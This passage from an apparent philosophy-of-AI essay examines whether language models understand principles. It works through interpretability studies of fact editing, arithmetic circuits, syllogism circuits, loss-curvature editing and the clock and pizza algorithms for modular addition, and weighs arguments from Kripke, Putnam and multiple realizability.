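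Davies thought that the neural networks of the time would fail the third condition. Such a network represents "coffee" by slightly different patterns of activity in "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee", so the inputs share no single property that could trigger a common mechanism. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. She thinks it is enough for the network to place inputs with similar meanings near one another, because it is then likely to process them similarly.

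She says a transformer does this through its embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers. This can't be the whole explanation, because "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark that opened for the 1889 World's Fair" share hardly any words, so their starting numbers won't be close together. Later layers have to link the two descriptions to the same thing. Features that respond to many descriptions of one thing are better evidence for her claim than the embedding layer.

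Budding's main evidence comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who looked for where the model GPT-J stores facts. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to find which ones brought the answer back. Perceptron layers in the middle of the network were important. They then changed the weights of one such layer so that it linked the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model gave the new location in response to paraphrases they hadn't used to make the edit, while most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding concludes that the edited layer acted as a kind of causal common factor.

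She calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and others changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the tracing method may not identify where the model stores a fact. The model may also spread a fact over several layers, in which case no single layer would be the common cause.

The location of the Eiffel Tower is also only one fact, which belongs to the framework's second tier. Arithmetic is a better test of whether a model tacitly knows a principle. In the network that adds modulo 113, erasing the directions for the five frequencies destroys performance across the whole table, as Davies's account predicts if one mechanism produces all the sums. Haiku's feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 also fits the account, because it contributes in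 several different contexts and replacing it changes the answer in the expected way. But it is a common cause only for sums with those two final digits. Haiku may tacitly know that such sums end in 5 and have no comparable mechanism for final digits in general.

Davies's account explains how a rule can guide a system that can't state the rule, and it gives researchers experiments to run. But it doesn't exclude the calculator, because the calculator's inputs mean numbers at least by convention, one mechanism performs every addition, and each digit always triggers that mechanism in the same way. The calculator even meets Davies's original third condition, which Budding had to relax for language models.

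She leaves open whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. One reason for doubt is that people can act on beliefs in almost any context but can usually use tacit knowledge in only one kind of activity, such as forming sentences. The calculator has the same limitation, which distinguishes it from Haiku. Someone who wants to count Haiku's adding features as understanding can point out that the model uses them in a wider range of contexts than merely tacit knowledge would allow.

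### Which rule the circuit follows

Saul Kripke (1982), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, posed a harder problem about following rules. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant a different operation, "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and otherwise it is 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both operations, but if you meant quus, you should have answered 5. Kripke's challenge is to find a fact about you that shows you meant plus.

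A training set raises the same problem in practice. Early in training, the network that adds modulo 113 got every training sum right and most of the others wrong, so it computed something like quus. A tester who tried only the training sums would have mistaken it for an adder. The table is small enough that researchers can settle the matter by trying all 12,769 sums, without looking at the circuit. The network also doesn't have to handle larger numbers such as 200, because it has no inputs for them and the table modulo 113 is complete without them.

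The problem is more serious for a language model because ordinary addition has no largest number. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their models on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose a model adds correctly up to twelve digits and becomes unreliable after that. Researchers can learn more from its circuit than from a list of correct answers. If they find that one path estimates the size of the result and that its estimates become too coarse for long numbers, they can predict where the model will go wrong before testing it on those sums.

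Kripke's sceptic would accept the prediction but say that it doesn't settle which rule the model is following. The model might be following the rule for addition and making mistakes on long numbers, or it might be correctly following a rule that agrees with addition only up to twelve digits. The weights are the same either way. Kripke himself pointed out that any real machine is finite and can break down. We can say that a calculator has malfunctioned because we know which function its designer intended, but nobody designed a language model's adding circuit.

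One reply is that training rewarded the model for predicting sums that people had mostly worked out correctly, so the circuit's job is to add, and departures from addition are errors. But the training text contained only finitely many sums, and these also fit the rule that stops at twelve digits. The other reply is that addition is the simpler rule. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone means only if there is already a fact about what that person means.

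Kripke's argument was about people first, so it doesn't show that machines are worse off. In the solution he found in Wittgenstein, a community counts someone as meaning addition by "plus" when her answers mostly agree with everyone else's and she accepts correction. A calculator can't accept correction, but a language model often can, in the sense that it withdraws a wrong answer when a user points out the mistake. It sometimes withdraws right answers too. Testing whether a model withdraws only its wrong answers would give us evidence about which rule it follows that we can't get from a diagram of its circuit.

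### Whether grasp requires stating the principle

A model's failure to describe its method correctly doesn't show that it doesn't grasp what it is doing. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, although internally it had combined a rough estimate with the final digit. People also follow rules of language that they can't describe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, people who have tacit knowledge of their language can rarely, if ever, say what they know. English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but few of them can state the rule they are following.

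A speaker can follow the rule for ordering adjectives without understanding it. We'd normally say that a linguist who can state the rule and explain why "red big bus" sounds wrong understands this part of English grammar better than other speakers. If principled understanding is a kind of explanatory understanding, as Beckmann and Queloz claim, it should resemble the linguist's grasp more than the ordinary speaker's. A circuit that merely produces correct answers is more like the ordinary speaker.

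Requiring a statement isn't enough either, because a system can repeat a statement without understanding it. An engineer could make a calculator display "carry the 1" after every sum. Haiku's explanation is better than that, because the school method does explain why the answer is 95. If grasping addition means being able to explain it correctly, Haiku passes, and it fails only if it must also describe the method that produced its own answer.

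People often fail that requirement too. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. People who add in their heads using a shortcut may likewise say they used the method they learned at school. This doesn't usually make us doubt that they understand addition, because they can also use the school method when they need to.

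The important question is therefore whether a system's explanation can guide what it does. Researchers could ask a model to add two long numbers by the method it described, writing down each step, and then change one of the carried digits halfway through. If the final answer changed to match, the written method would be controlling the result. If the model still gave the original answer, it would be calculating that answer separately from its explanation. A person who understands the method would either carry the altered digit through to the answer or notice the change and object.

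Researchers are also trying to use models' reports as evidence about their internal workings. Barez and colleagues treat this "introspective interpretability" as one of six research orientations in their survey, and they include procedures for validating the reports. Haiku's account of its addition shows why validation is necessary, since it was a fluent and correct explanation of how to add but did not accurately describe how the model had added.

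### Principles found at the time of use

The circuit that adds modulo 113 stays the same after training. If someone showed the network a few sums modulo 59, it would still add modulo 113. The circuit therefore provides crystallized understanding but not fluid understanding, which involves finding new principles while working on a problem. Beckmann and Queloz borrow this distinction from psychologists' work on intelligence.

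Fluidity isn't necessary for understanding. A retired mathematician who can no longer learn new theories may still understand the old ones. Beckmann and Queloz discuss critics such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, who say that language models combine "heuristics" or "program templates" acquired in training. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a template can itself be a grasp of structure. This is a fair reply if the template is general enough, but it doesn't settle whether a calculator grasps the principle behind the algorithm it runs.

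The standard test of fluid ability is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet designed. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. Beckmann and Queloz say that these puzzles are intuitive for people but usually harder for language models.

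That remark is out of date, because newer models solve most of the puzzles in the original version of the benchmark. This is good evidence that they can solve problems that depend on a rule they haven't been told. The organisers don't publish the puzzles they use for official scores, so the models probably didn't recall the answers. The results weaken any argument that language models can only apply principles fixed in training.

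The scores don't show how the models solve the puzzles. A model might infer the rule and apply it, write out many possible rules and keep one that fits the examples, or match the puzzle to a template it learned from thousands of similar ones, since developers can train on public puzzles and generate more. These processes can produce the same score but depend to different degrees on finding a new principle. The templates that worry the critics could also be general procedures for finding rules. The procedure would then be crystallized and its results fluid, and the two kinds of understanding would be less distinct than they seem.

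Current circuit tracing can't show how the models solve these puzzles, because it explains one token at a time and a solution may take thousands. Researchers could also study the models' written reasoning. If a model writes that blue squares fall until they hit a red one and then uses that sentence to draw the grid, it has something close to explicit knowledge of the rule, in Budding's sense. To test whether the model uses the sentence, researchers could replace "red" with "green" and see whether the squares stop at green. This test is worth running before relying on the written rule, because Haiku gave a mistaken account of its own addition.

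## When good and shallow mechanisms work side by side

A large language model has room to keep both memorised answers and general methods, whereas the network that adds modulo 113 lost its memorised sums once it had a method. Beckmann and Queloz describe such a model as a "motley mix" of recited text, shortcuts and general circuits, several of which work on the same task at once. Examples include Haiku's parallel paths for addition, the two routes to "basketball" and the local rules in Othello-GPT.

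These mechanisms sometimes strengthen or suppress one another, but Beckmann and Queloz find little sign of central control. They treat features that track how confident a model is in its answer as early but scattered signs of such control. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ widely in expertise and mostly work alone. If one member has a good method but the others outvote it, it is unclear whether the committee understands the problem.

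### A syllogism circuit and the content of the premises

Beckmann and Queloz use the syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, to illustrate how a shallow mechanism can override a good one. A syllogism's validity depends only on its form, so "All pilots are people, all people are blond, so all pilots are blond" is valid even though the second premise is false.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, an early model with 345 million parameters. They gave it arguments made of letters, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and compared its scores for C and B as the next word. By patching activations from one run into another, they traced a circuit with four steps:

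1. Early attention heads raise the score of B, because B followed "All A are" the first time.
2. Induction heads pick up the fact that B occurs in both premises.
3. Another head uses this to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it now outscores B.

When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with average values, performance fell. When they did the same to all the other heads instead, performance on the letter arguments recovered completely. The circuit also still worked after a change from letters to numbers and from "All A are B" to "Each A is B".

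Beckmann and Queloz call this "a formal circuit that correctly processes logical structure", which is too generous. Kim and colleagues describe it as error correction and say it differs from the way a human expert applies rules of inference. It resembles the GPT-2 Small circuit that finds "Mary" by discarding the name that occurs twice. A network that only discarded the repeated term would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid syllogisms, in 15 forms, so their results can't rule this out. The model was at least 60% accurate on only four of the forms, and 4% accurate on the worst.

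They then replaced the letters with words. The circuit was still necessary, both for believable premises and for false ones like those about blond pilots. With false premises, however, the circuit alone no longer matched the whole model's performance. They also swapped the subject of the argument, such as "pilots", for another word, which should not affect whether C beats B. The swap didn't change the average gap between the two scores when the arguments used letters, but it reduced the average gap by 0.66 when they used words. That is about three times the original gap, although the effect varied greatly between arguments.

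These results show that the content of the premises affects the outcome. They are weaker evidence that other mechanisms drown out the circuit, as Beckmann and Queloz put it. If the other heads only interfered, the circuit should have done better without them, but it did worse on false premises. The model seems to need something outside the circuit for these arguments. The effect of content also varies between models. Llama-3.2-1B was right on 100% of the letter arguments, 81% of those with true premises and 70% with false ones, while Pythia-1B did better with false premises (43%) than with true ones (31%).

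Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested whether newer models could judge validity. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms, covering valid and invalid forms with both plausible and implausible content. For example, "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; therefore, some apples are institutions" is valid but implausible. Their "content effect" is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility.

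| Model | Accuracy | Content effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 58% | 44 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 78% | 31 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 85% | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 5 |

Simple probes could detect both validity and plausibility in the models' activations, most clearly about three quarters of the way through the layers. In one experiment, Valentino and colleagues compared each argument's activations with stored examples to decide whether it was valid, and then steered the model accordingly. A three-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, and its content effect fell from 17.5 points to 4.

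Part of the gain may come from the verdicts of the researchers' classifier, rather than from the model using a right answer it had already worked out. The researchers had labelled the stored examples as valid or invalid, and steering in one direction made the model more accurate on valid arguments, while steering in the other made it more accurate on invalid ones. The activations contain enough information to judge validity, but this experiment doesn't trace a circuit that judges it.

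### Separating weights by how widely a model uses them

Tracing circuits one at a time can't show how much of a model consists of general mechanisms. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tries to sort a model's weights in bulk. The loss is the prediction error that training reduces, and its curvature measures how sharply that error rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

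Weights that store one memorised passage have high curvature for that passage, because a small change to them stops the model from reciting it. But they hardly matter for other texts, and different passages depend on different combinations of weights. Averaged over many texts, the memorising weights therefore have lower curvature than widely shared ones. For example, a combination with a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest averages 0.01, while one with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1.

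Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of text to estimate these averages for OLMo-2, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. They split the weights of some perceptron layers into components and ranked them by average curvature. In three layers, they kept the top components that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it managed 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its losses on other tasks varied a great deal:

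| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Beckmann and Queloz cite this work as systematic confirmation of the motley mix, and mention the losses in recitation and factual recall but not the loss in mathematics. That loss is awkward for them because their main example of principled understanding is arithmetic. On one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word until the last step, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

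Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the sums, or may calculate them with precise machinery that it needs for few texts. The second explanation matters for the three-tier framework because it means that curvature measures how widely a model uses a component, not how good the component is. A crude habit that helped with nearly every sentence would look more curved than an exact adding circuit if few texts contained sums. The same applies to facts. Recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on naming companies' chief executives dropped by 78%. It would be odd to say that the model had understood the first kind and merely memorised the second.

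A second experiment by Merullo and colleagues is a better example of a shallow mechanism overriding a good one. They trained an image classifier with random labels on a tenth of its training pictures, and the network could learn those labels only by memorising them. It gave the random label for 82% of the mislabelled pictures and the correct label for about 11%. After they deleted the flat components, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the correct one for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67% to about 72%. The network could evidently already recognise most of the mislabelled pictures, but its memory of the random labels was overriding that ability.

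### Right answers from fractured representations

The idea of a motley mix assumes that at least one of the mechanisms is good. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suggest a more pessimistic possibility, which they call the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They think ordinary training tends to produce networks that handle what should be one thing in several redundant pieces (fractured), and that these pieces interfere with unrelated ones (entangled). They use the hypothesis to challenge the belief that a network's internal representations improve as developers make it larger.

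Suppose a model adds final digits correctly in prices and in dates, but uses separate machinery for each. Repairing an error in one would leave the same error in the other. If the machinery for dates were also entangled with the machinery for spelling, the repair might change how the model spells the names of months. None of this would show in the model's ordinary answers. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem as a gap between two kinds of equivalence, because two networks can agree on all observed data and still respond differently when researchers change something inside them.

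If the hypothesis held for an ability, no single circuit would unify the cases, so Beckmann and Queloz could not answer the sceptic by pointing to the good circuit among the shortcuts. Some findings count against it as a general rule. The network that adds modulo 113 uses one method for the whole table, and Haiku uses much of the same circuit for opposites in English, French and Chinese. Haiku's separate entries for pairs of final digits, however, look more fractured. Because the hypothesis describes a tendency, researchers would have to check it for each ability by changing one part and seeing whether all related cases change together.

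### Mechanism, task or whole system

Beckmann and Queloz judge models task by task, but they also write of "understanding-bearing mechanisms" that other mechanisms may overwhelm. It is therefore unclear whether they attribute understanding to the model or to one of its mechanisms.

If the mechanism itself understands, the evidence is easy to interpret, because interpretability researchers study mechanisms. But a circuit by itself is much like a pocket calculator. This option would also imply, oddly, that the image classifier understood what was in a picture it mislabelled, because one part of it could recognise the object. We wouldn't say that a company understands a risk because one engineer does, if her reports never affect its decisions.

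Attributing understanding task by task avoids this problem because it depends on the mechanisms that produce the answers. But it is hard to decide what counts as one task. Llama-3.2-1B completes every letter syllogism correctly and fails on nearly a third of syllogisms with false premises. If these are two tasks, the model might understand the first but not the second. Anyone could then defend a claim of understanding by narrowing the task to the cases where the model succeeds. To prevent this, the subject matter has to determine what counts as one task. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are true, so a model that understands validity has to handle premises that say apples are institutions as well as premises that say they are fruit.

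A stricter option is to say that the whole system understands only if the better mechanism determines the answer when the others disagree with it. Researchers can test this with cases designed to produce disagreement, such as mislabelled pictures or valid arguments that seem implausible. Where the mechanisms agree, as when Haiku's rough estimate and final digit together give 95, combining them does no harm.

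This last option seems the best of the three, provided it applies to one subject at a time. Like the question "Does S understand T?", it treats the system as what understands, and it explains why the mixture matters. It also makes understanding a matter of degree. Form has much more control over the verdicts of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model than over those of the smallest Llama. The content effect is an imperfect measure of this control, though, because it also rises if a model answers "valid" too often. All the models in these experiments are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how much control form has over the verdicts of the largest systems.

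### Human shortcuts and the question of trust

Beckmann and Queloz consider the reply that relying on heuristics doesn't rule out understanding, because people rely on shortcuts and parallel processes too. For example, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that both people and models tend to judge a syllogism valid if they find its conclusion believable, whatever its form. If this tendency ruled out understanding, most people wouldn't understand logical validity.

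They answer that people can notice a shortcut and override it, and that people have a drive, which models lack, to find a few unifying principles. They quote Einstein's view that finding such principles is the aim of all science. The answer is partly convincing, but it compares models with people at their best. Participants in syllogism experiments often fail to override their beliefs, and science is the work of many people correcting one another over a long time.

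It would be fairer to compare what a student and a model can each do when prompted to take care. A student misled by a believable conclusion can replace the words with letters and check again. Llama-3.2-1B makes no errors when the arguments use letters, so a researcher could ask it to make the same substitution before answering. If it did so correctly and kept to the result, the better mechanism could determine its answer. Valentino and colleagues report earlier findings that reasoning step by step makes models more accurate at logical deduction but doesn't fully remove the influence of content.

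Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model "cannot ground the same epistemic trust we grant to more parsimonious minds". Correct answers don't show which mechanisms produced them, and even where researchers have found a good circuit, a shallower mechanism may determine the answer. This is a good reason for caution about unfamiliar problems, where shortcuts are most likely to fail, but a weaker one for familiar problems. People trust calculators because they have a long record of being right, not because they understand anything. Even if its mechanisms are untidy, a model with a similar record on a certain kind of problem could earn the same trust, but only for problems of that kind.

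## The objection that different mechanisms can yield the same understanding

Two systems may be able to understand the same thing through different mechanisms. If so, a researcher who knows only one of the mechanisms may fail to find it in the other system and wrongly conclude that the system doesn't understand.

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same mental or functional state. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the classic case for it in 1967, when he argued against the theory that each mental state is a particular physical state of the brain. Octopuses and mammals can both be hungry, but their nervous systems differ so much that hunger is very probably not the same physical state in both. Putnam proposed that hunger is a functional state, defined by its causes and effects. In 1974, Jerry Fodor applied similar reasoning to the sciences. People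 can pay with shell beads, banknotes or a signed cheque, and economists can state laws about payments although these things have nothing interesting in common physically.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, say that whether we can reasonably describe a language model as having knowledge or representing the world arguably depends on its internal structure. A critic can accept this and still ask which structures count. If understanding can take different physical forms, as hunger and payment can, then no particular circuit is necessary for it. Denying that a model understands because it lacks a circuit found in another network, or in people, would then be the chauvinism that Block warned about with his Martians.

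If different mechanisms can yield the same understanding, researchers can't deny that a system understands just because it lacks a favoured mechanism. They can still attribute understanding to a system because it has a good one. Beckmann and Queloz mostly avoid arguing from a missing mechanism, because they deny understanding to models that recite or take shortcuts, which are mechanisms those models do have.

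Linguists have also used multiple realizability to argue in the opposite direction. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) reply to Steven Piantadosi's claim that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. They point out that birds and aeroplanes both fly, but nobody concludes that birds burn jet fuel. They also repeat a question that the philosopher Rosa Cao put to Piantadosi in a public discussion, about two students who pass an exam, one because she understood the material and the other because he cheated. Their identical marks clearly don't show that they used the same process.

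This claim differs from Putnam's. He described one mental state with several physical bases, whereas only one of Cao's students understands. Like Block's tape, her example is a reason to examine a system's internal mechanisms. Kodner and colleagues then argue that language models work quite differently from people. Models learn from several orders of magnitude more text, by a training procedure that neuroscientists consider biologically implausible, and they have access to thousands of recent words at once. These differences are good reasons not to treat a language model as a theory of human language, but weak reasons to deny that it understands, since an octopus's nervous system is also very unlike ours.

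### Two ways to add on a circle

Small networks that do modular addition are a good test of the objection because researchers can write down the methods the networks use. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two such networks to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, and the other had its attention fixed to give every position the same weight. Both learned to add perfectly, and both represented the numbers as points on circles.

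The ordinary transformer used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which adds the angles of the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues call this method the clock. The other network used a method they call the pizza, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers and works out the answer from where that point lies.

On a clock face, 8 + 6 gives 2, and the point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. The sum 11 + 3 also gives 2, but its midpoint lies in the direction of 1, opposite 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the straight line through 1 and 7, and pairs that add up to 3 have theirs on a different line. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

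If w is the angle from one number to the next on a circle, the two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance from the centre to the midpoint between the two numbers. It depends on the difference between the numbers, not their sum. On the clock face, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, the factor is zero and every answer gets the same score. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, although 9 + 3 gives a different answer from 10 + 4.

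No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some come close. The network's three main circles had frequencies of 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 29, the factor is only about 0.08 at frequency 3, but about 0.44 at 17 and 0.39 at 44, so the other two circles can make up for the weak one. When the researchers kept only one circle, the pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. It reached 100% with three more circles, which placed the nearly opposite pairs close together. The clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

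The two networks probably learned different methods because they could do different kinds of calculation. The clock method has to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention can do. A network without working attention has only its neurons, which can easily compute absolute values. The pizza method uses them to compute |cos t| − |sin t|, which is roughly equal to cos 2t. If t is the direction of the midpoint, this doubles the angle and gives the direction of the sum without multiplying the two inputs.

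Zhong and colleagues tested which formula better fitted the network with fixed attention. When they isolated one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how sensitive each score was to small changes in each input. The pizza method should be equally sensitive to both inputs, and the similarity between the two sensitivities was 99% in this network but only 33% in the ordinary transformer.

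They then trained many networks with different amounts of working attention. As attention increased, the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and some seemed to use a clock on one circle and a pizza on another. But only about 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the methods those networks used for later study. Someone who required a clock before attributing principled understanding would have rejected most of these networks, including ones that did just as well on new sums.

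### Two explanations of the same kind of network

Researchers found two different methods, clock and pizza, in different networks. On a related task, researchers disagreed about which method the same kind of network uses. The task is to combine two shuffles of five cards and find the single shuffle that has the same effect. The order of the two shuffles matters, so the 120 possible shuffles give 14,400 ordered pairs. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group.

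In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices and compares the result with every candidate answer:

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for shuffle a, c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If c is the right answer, the three matrices cancel and the total is as large as possible. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the formula becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case. The researchers found that two families of matrices explained about 85% of the variation in the network's scores. When they replaced the relevant neurons' activations with the matrix entries their theory predicted, the prediction error fell by 70%.

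In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network runs many simple checks, such as whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5. One shuffle moves that card to some middle position, and the other moves the card in some middle position to position 5. The check passes only if the two middle positions are the same. A neuron can test this by giving the five middle positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, so that the two numbers add up to zero exactly when the positions match. The results of 25 such checks are enough to identify any shuffle. The shuffles that pass any one check form what mathematicians call a coset.

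For the vast majority of neurons, the values were almost constant within cosets, which the matrix theory doesn't predict. Stander and colleagues then replaced the neurons' usual function, which turns negative values into zero, with the absolute value. This should do no harm on their account, because only the difference between zero and non-zero matters. Accuracy was 100% and the prediction error fell. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simple case of whether a shuffle is odd or even. They also proved that counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the matrix formula, so the match between the formula and the scores supports both theories.

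Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the matrices rearrange a small set of points that the network has learned, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. This explains why one team found matrices and the other found groups of permutations.

They tested the new explanation by turning it into a proof. A computer program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and calculates the percentage of inputs the network is guaranteed to get right. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a bad explanation makes it weak. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but takes longer. For networks trained on shuffles of five objects, the new explanation gave a guarantee three times faster than trying every input, and the guarantee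 was at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. This is progress, but the new explanation doesn't yet give such a strong guarantee for most of the networks.

### Whether these count as the same principle

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argues that the clock and the pizza differ only superficially, because both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a whole number from 0 to 14 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. A network adding modulo 59 can't use exact remainders, because 59 is prime. But if a neuron with frequency 15 is strongly active for one number, it is also strongly active for the numbers 4 above and below it, because 59/15 is about 4. Such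 neurons narrow the answer down to a few candidates, and neurons with other frequencies rule out the wrong ones. When the paper relabels the numbers to suit each neuron's frequency, pizza neurons look almost identical to simpler ones.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the shapes that networks' scores form across all pairs of inputs. It argues that networks trained on modular addition tend to learn a common shape, although their intermediate layers can differ.

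Whether the methods are "the same" depends on how finely we describe them, as Cao argued about multiple realizability in a 2022 article. Putnam thought it very likely that quite different bodies could share a mental state. Cao argued that this looks much less likely given how much neurons do. If a state's function includes all the details of that activity, hardly anything but a brain could perform it. A coarser description includes more systems, perhaps some that nobody would credit with a mind.

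If we describe an adding network's function as "gives the right sum modulo 59", a stored table of 3,481 answers has the same function. If we include every step of the calculation, the clock and the pizza count as different methods, and so do two clocks with different frequencies. At an intermediate level of detail, the clock and the pizza both place numbers on circles, get partial information about the sum from each circle and combine it to find the answer. This seems the right level for judging whether a system has a principle, because it separates general methods from stored answers without requiring one design. We judge people in much the same way. If one student adds 47 and 38 by carrying the 1, and another adds 50 and 38 and takes away 3, a teacher would normally say that both understand addition.

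The details of a mechanism can still matter. If a student's method of addition became unreliable whenever the two numbers she was adding differed by a certain amount, her teacher would think her grasp of addition weaker. A pizza network with only one circle has this weakness, though the complete network doesn't.

### Whether a network has only one mechanism

The objection has so far assumed that each network has a definite mechanism, even if researchers struggle to find it. Méloux and colleagues question this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They describe two ways to explain a network, either finding a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then interpreting that circuit, or starting with a candidate algorithm and searching the network for states that correspond to its steps. Neither way gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit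 had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm matched different parts of it.

Suppose a tiny network has to say whether exactly one of two switches is on. One neuron adds up the switches, giving 0, 1 or 2. Another gives 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts twice the second value from the first and answers "yes" if the result is positive. We can interpret the first neuron as counting the switches that are on, or as only detecting whether at least one is. Both interpretations correctly predict the network's answer for every input, even if we patch in either neuron's value from another input.

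Causal abstraction, a popular framework for matching networks with algorithms, uses a mapping to translate a network's internal states into an algorithm's variables. If the mapping is good, changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding states in the network. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, but the definition doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a limit, and under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm, so a match gives no information about the network.

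This is probably because a layer's activations often contain enough information to recover the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover it and calculate the algorithm's steps itself, just as a complicated probe can compute the property it is supposed to detect. Putnam raised a similar worry in 1988, when he argued that even a rock goes through a series of states that someone could match to the steps of any program. A common answer is that the match must also hold in situations that didn't occur. Causal abstraction already includes a requirement of this kind, but it doesn't help if any mapping is allowed.

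### What to require of a mechanism

Defenders of internal criteria can avoid chauvinism if they define the criteria by what a mechanism achieves. They can ask whether one structure unifies many cases, whether the system uses it for more than one purpose, and whether changing it changes the answers in all the cases it is supposed to cover. The clock and pizza algorithms both unify thousands of sums, unlike a stored table. Beckmann and Queloz's definition of principled understanding mostly has this form, because it requires a compact algorithm but doesn't specify which one. Their first tier is more open to the objection, since it requires a single feature.

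Abstract criteria also help when researchers can't agree on the algorithm. The card-shuffling network uses a small set of structures to produce 14,400 answers, whether it multiplies matrices or compares positions. It therefore has a general method, and its place in the three-tier framework doesn't depend on which account is right.

But this works only if the competing explanations are all reasonable. With unrestricted mappings, someone could find a compact algorithm in a network that had only memorised its answers. Researchers therefore have to limit the mappings, usually to linear ones. This often works well, as it did for Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours", but Sutter and colleagues point out that it assumes networks store information linearly. If a network stores some information in another way, researchers who accept only linear mappings will miss it and may wrongly deny that the network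 represents it. Allowing more complicated mappings brings back the risk of finding whatever one looks for, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a balance.

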